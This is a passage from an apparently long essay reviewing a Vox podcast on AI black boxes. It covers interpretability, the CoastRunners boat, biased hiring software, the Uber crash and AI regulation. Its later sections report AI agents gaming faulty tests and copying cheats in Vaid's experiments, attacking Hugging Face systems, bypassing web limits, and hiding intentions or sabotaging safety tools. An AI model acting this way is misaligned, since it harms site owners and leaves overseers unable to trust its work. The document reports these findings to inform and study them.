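A diagram of this kind could be plausible but wrong, so the team also switched features off or changed them, and the answers shifted in ways that fitted the diagram. The last-digit feature also appeared in text with no written sum, such as some lists of journal articles, where the year of publication follows from the volume number and the year the journal began.

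When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn to do at school. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, but learned to do addition some other way. A chatbot can therefore give a fluent, sensible account of its own reasoning that is wrong.

The same paper has an example of planning. The researchers gave Claude the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before Claude began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Although Claude was trained on one word at a time, it had learned to prepare for a word several places ahead, which the researchers hadn't expected.

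Lindsey and colleagues say their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the diagrams captured only part of the computation, and a person needed a few hours to understand the diagram for a prompt of a few dozen words. The figure of a quarter doesn't apply to everything Claude does, because the researchers chose short prompts that suited the method, and people now give models jobs that run to many thousands of words.

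### Interpretability in 2026

Every leading AI company now has a team trying to work out what its own models are doing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In December 2025 Google DeepMind released the largest open set of interpretability tools so far. The company calls the tools "a microscope" and hopes to find "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state". Claude's claim to have carried the 1 is a harmless example of such a discrepancy.

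Investigators of a more serious case still depended on what the models had written. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving a coding benchmark attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios quotes reasoning that investigators read afterwards, in which one agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. There was so much material that the outside investigators handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as "often-unreliable". The written reasoning was valuable here, but the addition experiment is a reason to doubt that such reasoning is always complete.

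Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, told Axios that developers still can't design a model's specific behaviours as they would with ordinary software, and are "sort of growing it" instead. Evan Hubinger, who leads the testing of Anthropic's alignment methods, wrote in September 2026 that checking models for misaligned behaviour "is starting to get really hard". He said auditors would need new techniques to keep up, such as interpretability, which suggests that they weren't yet relying on it much.

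## The second episode, July 2023: relying on systems that cannot be predicted

Vox released "The Black Box: In AI we trust?" on 19 July 2023, a week after the first episode. Hassenfeld conceded early in the episode that engineers don't always understand exactly how their inventions work when they first design them. According to Podchaser's transcript, he argued that AI is different because researchers often can't predict the outcome either, and "can't really steer these systems all that well". Most of the episode is about why companies and armies rely on such systems anyway. The main example, a boat in a video game, is sound, but some of the real cases that follow had less to do with AI than Hassenfeld suggested.

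### The boat on fire

CoastRunners is a motorboat racing game. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI used it to test reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually repeats more of the ones that earn a reward. They wanted the boat to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the others. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei explain in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) that they had assumed a high score would mean a well-run race.

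The program found a lagoon where the boat could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. The boat kept catching fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but its score was on average 20 percent higher than human players' scores.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose each target is worth 100 points and a boat that completes the course hits 30 of them, for a total of 3,000. If another boat circles the lagoon every ten seconds and earns 300 points a lap, it reaches 3,000 in 100 seconds and can keep going.

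DeepMind (2020) treats the points as a "shaping reward", which a program receives on the way to its goal, and notes that such a reward can change which strategy is best unless it is "potential-based". In the simplest version, the designers give every position on the course a value Φ and reward each move with Φ(new position) − Φ(old position). A boat that goes in a circle ends up where it started, so its rewards for the loop add up to zero.

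Hassenfeld used the boat to introduce the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers want, in the way they want it. The boat isn't really an example of a black box, because Amodei could explain its behaviour as soon as he looked at how the game awarded points, without knowing anything about the numbers inside the program. Interpretability might have helped him spot the problem sooner, but he would still have had to come up with a better scoring rule.

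OpenAI suggested having the program imitate human players, or having people rate its behaviour. Companies now use such ratings to train chatbots, but the ratings are also a kind of score, and a chatbot can score well by pleasing people without being right.

### Amazon, Uber and Libya

Piper said that an Amazon hiring program had learned from ten years of CVs that the company generally preferred men. Hassenfeld added that Amazon "never actually used this AI in the real world". The original report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), is less clear-cut. It cites people familiar with the project who said that recruiters looked at the program's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon told Dastin that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Dastin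 also traces the bias to the CVs Amazon received, most of which came from men, which isn't quite the same as the company preferring to hire men.

Amazon's team had built 500 models and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms. The models marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the models neutral to the terms it knew about, but couldn't be sure that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The models also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Their results were almost random, and Amazon shut the project down.

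Hassenfeld's next case was that of Elaine Herzberg, who was killed by one of Uber's self-driving test cars in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. He said Uber "didn't include jaywalkers in the training data". The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such crashes in the US, attributed the omission to the system's design. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software kept changing its classification of her and each time discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing.

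| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms, so they had programmed it to wait one second before braking while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. After that second it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision altogether. Braking could not, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Uber had also switched off the collision warning and automatic braking that Volvo had built into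 the car.

The investigators concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She had looked down towards her phone 23 times in the last three minutes or so, and they thought she would probably have had time to react if she had been paying attention. They also blamed Uber for doing too little about "automation complacency", people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Hassenfeld's larger warning was about this kind of uncritical reliance, so the official account would have supported it better than the story about training data.

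He also said that a UN panel had "determined" that an autonomous Turkish drone may have killed Libyan soldiers with nobody controlling it. In the text reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the panel wrote that drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, had hunted down retreating forces in 2020, and that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not report that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or that one had attacked while disconnected. The "significant casualties" in its next paragraph are an air-defence system's losses.

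The manufacturer denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The matter would be hard to settle from the battlefield, because a Kargu-2 looks the same whether a person or its software chooses the target. Hassenfeld's "may have" was therefore right, and "determined" was too strong. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the debate over a first death misses more important questions, such as whether the drone's software can recognise a wounded fighter or one trying to surrender.

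### Why people hand over decisions

Piper gave two reasons why people would let AI make decisions despite these risks. The first was cost. A program can screen thousands of job applicants, set salaries or pick people to fire for much less than a company would pay staff to do it, and a company that knows about the risk may still think the savings are worth it. The second was competition. Firms that pay people to make decisions may lose business to firms that use AI, and generals don't want to be "still fighting on horses" when the other side has guns.

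Hassenfeld introduced the third reason, that AI may find solutions people would miss. He mentioned US military research into systems that could help soldiers decide whom to treat first on the battlefield. This reason is the most awkward one, because advice is most valuable when no expert would have thought of it, which is also when experts are least able to check it. Piper imagined advice that works well at first, so people stop checking it and follow it even when it looks wrong. She said that in a world more complicated than a game of Go, a brilliant move may succeed by creating side effects or risks that nobody is evaluating.

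Competition can also push companies away from AI. Amazon gave up on its program, however cheap it might have been, because executives lost hope in it. But an employer will notice useless recommendations much sooner than unfair ones, and rejected applicants can't object to a tool they don't know about. Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told Dastin that they might never know an employer had used one. The pressures Piper described are therefore most dangerous where mistakes harm someone other than the decision-maker.

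### Samuel's remedies

Sigal Samuel said it was "sort of unclear" what anyone could do. One option was interpretability, but she suspected that the complexity that makes these systems hard to understand also helps make them powerful. Another was to have AI systems monitor other AI systems, which she called "a little bit circular" because people would then have to trust the monitor.

Samuel was more hopeful about regulation. The European Union was considering rules that would make companies show that AI products for high-risk uses were safe, and she asked why AI should be treated more leniently than medicines, which need approval before sale. Hassenfeld replied that drug regulators know which tests to ask for, but researchers often discover what an AI system can do only after its release. He also doubted that regulators would hold large technology companies to account. Samuel recalled that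 Facebook had publicly welcomed regulation while keeping control of its data and avoiding outside audits.

The European proposal became law as the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Its bans on certain uses took effect in February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models in August 2025. Most of the rules on high-risk uses, which include hiring, were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for hiring. Once the rules apply, most developers of high-risk systems will assess their own compliance, which is much weaker than the approval Samuel had in mind.

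Hassenfeld also brought up a Time article calling for an indefinite ban on AI research. Samuel thought a ban would sacrifice too much, including possible cures for diseases. She wanted to slow down instead, either by pausing work on more powerful systems for a few years or by letting research continue while companies delayed releases. Hassenfeld pointed out how much money companies could make from AI and how much cooperation a slowdown would take. Samuel answered that societies had held back from human cloning. No general slowdown in AI followed, and the comparison is only partly encouraging because few companies or armies stood to gain much from cloning people.

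### Agents that cheat, 2026

The boat had only a score to go by, and nobody had told it to finish the race. Current AI systems can read instructions in plain English, so one might hope that writing down what people want would solve the problem.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with AI agents, systems that use tools and work with little human direction. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, as the boat did. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code merely to satisfy the tests, and told the agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote such code anyway, typically by making it return the wrong answer that the test expected. Vaid ran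 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each session of a model as one agent.

Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence telling the teams that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Single agents that saw the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that didn't see it cheated in 4 of 68. Like the boat, many agents pursued what the automatic check rewarded, although they had been given a rule against it.

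Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. Vaid suggests that the agents treated acceptance as permission. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent. But most agents still copied the cheat, and Vaid acknowledges that the record also gave them a method that worked.

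One of the experiments is directly relevant to Samuel's doubts about using AI to monitor AI. An AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The reviewer was the same model as the workers, so it could spot cheats in other agents' code that it might well have written itself. But 59 of the 172 agents that later saw the reviewed cheats in the record cheated anyway.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent when the honest agents stayed silent. In a separate experiment with teams, 82 percent of agents still cheated when the warning came after the system had accepted the cheat.

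These numbers don't measure how often AI agents cheat in general, because about four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The habit also didn't always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

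Similar behaviour has occurred outside such experiments. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool. US federal, state and local government agencies ran some of the websites. In one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, saying it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

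Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", but it was assessing its own product, and it left out details to protect the organisations involved. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company did act on the findings by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. In July 2023 Hassenfeld had mostly talked about people following bad advice from AI, whereas in these cases the AI took the action itself.

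### The "Terminator" scenario

Hassenfeld opened the episode with clips of murderous computers from films, but he thought the most likely catastrophe had more to do with people relying on AI in more and more ways than with a superintelligent AI turning on them. Piper agreed that the AI in her examples isn't "trying to trick you", but said this was the danger "before we get into" deliberately hostile AI, so she hadn't ruled that out. Focusing on reliance was sensible for a general audience, since someone who finds killer robots ridiculous can still accept the argument about hiring and self-driving cars.

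People who worry more about deliberate misbehaviour would answer that it can grow out of mistakes like the boat's. They can point to a November 2025 Anthropic experiment on the effects of reward hacking. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* reports that researchers trained a model on real coding tasks from Claude's development, and that it began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to. Anthropic's 2026 case studies include agents that altered records, hid a code change and tried to steer a human coworker.

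If such behaviour became common, it would undermine the episode's closing advice that powerful institutions should stay sceptical of AI. A sceptical person who checks on a boat will see it going in circles, but checking is much less useful if the system has altered the records.

So far, the evidence from real incidents is milder. Anthropic examined several cases in which Claude carried out real cyberattacks during security exercises. It found that the models' aim was always to solve the exercise and that they never tried to conceal what they had done. In some cases they tried to stop. Less reassuringly, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked after researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation. These incidents are closer to the boat than to the Terminator, although the boat, unlike Claude, had no way of knowing that it might hurt anyone.

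### *Good Robot*

Unexplainable took up the more catastrophic fears in March 2025 with *Good Robot*, a four-part series by Julia Longoria, made with Future Perfect, the section of Vox for which Piper and Samuel wrote. Vox (2025) announced it as an account of the rise of AI and "the ideologies of the people making it". The first episode was about why technology leaders were worried about paper clips, a reference to a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making as many paper clips as possible uses up the whole world to do it. This is the CoastRunners problem on a much larger scale. According to Vox's *Good Robot #1*, the last episode was about whether people can take control as the world fills with robots.

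Resnick probably had no part in the *Good Robot* series. Vox's credits for the 2024 Webby Awards still list him as a senior producer and as co-creator of Unexplainable, along with Hassenfeld and Byrd Pinkerton. But WNYC's *Julia Longoria Presents Good Robot* (2025) describes the series as Longoria's, and Vox's August 2025 list of the Unexplainable team did not include Resnick. That list dates from five months after the series, so he could still have edited a draft.
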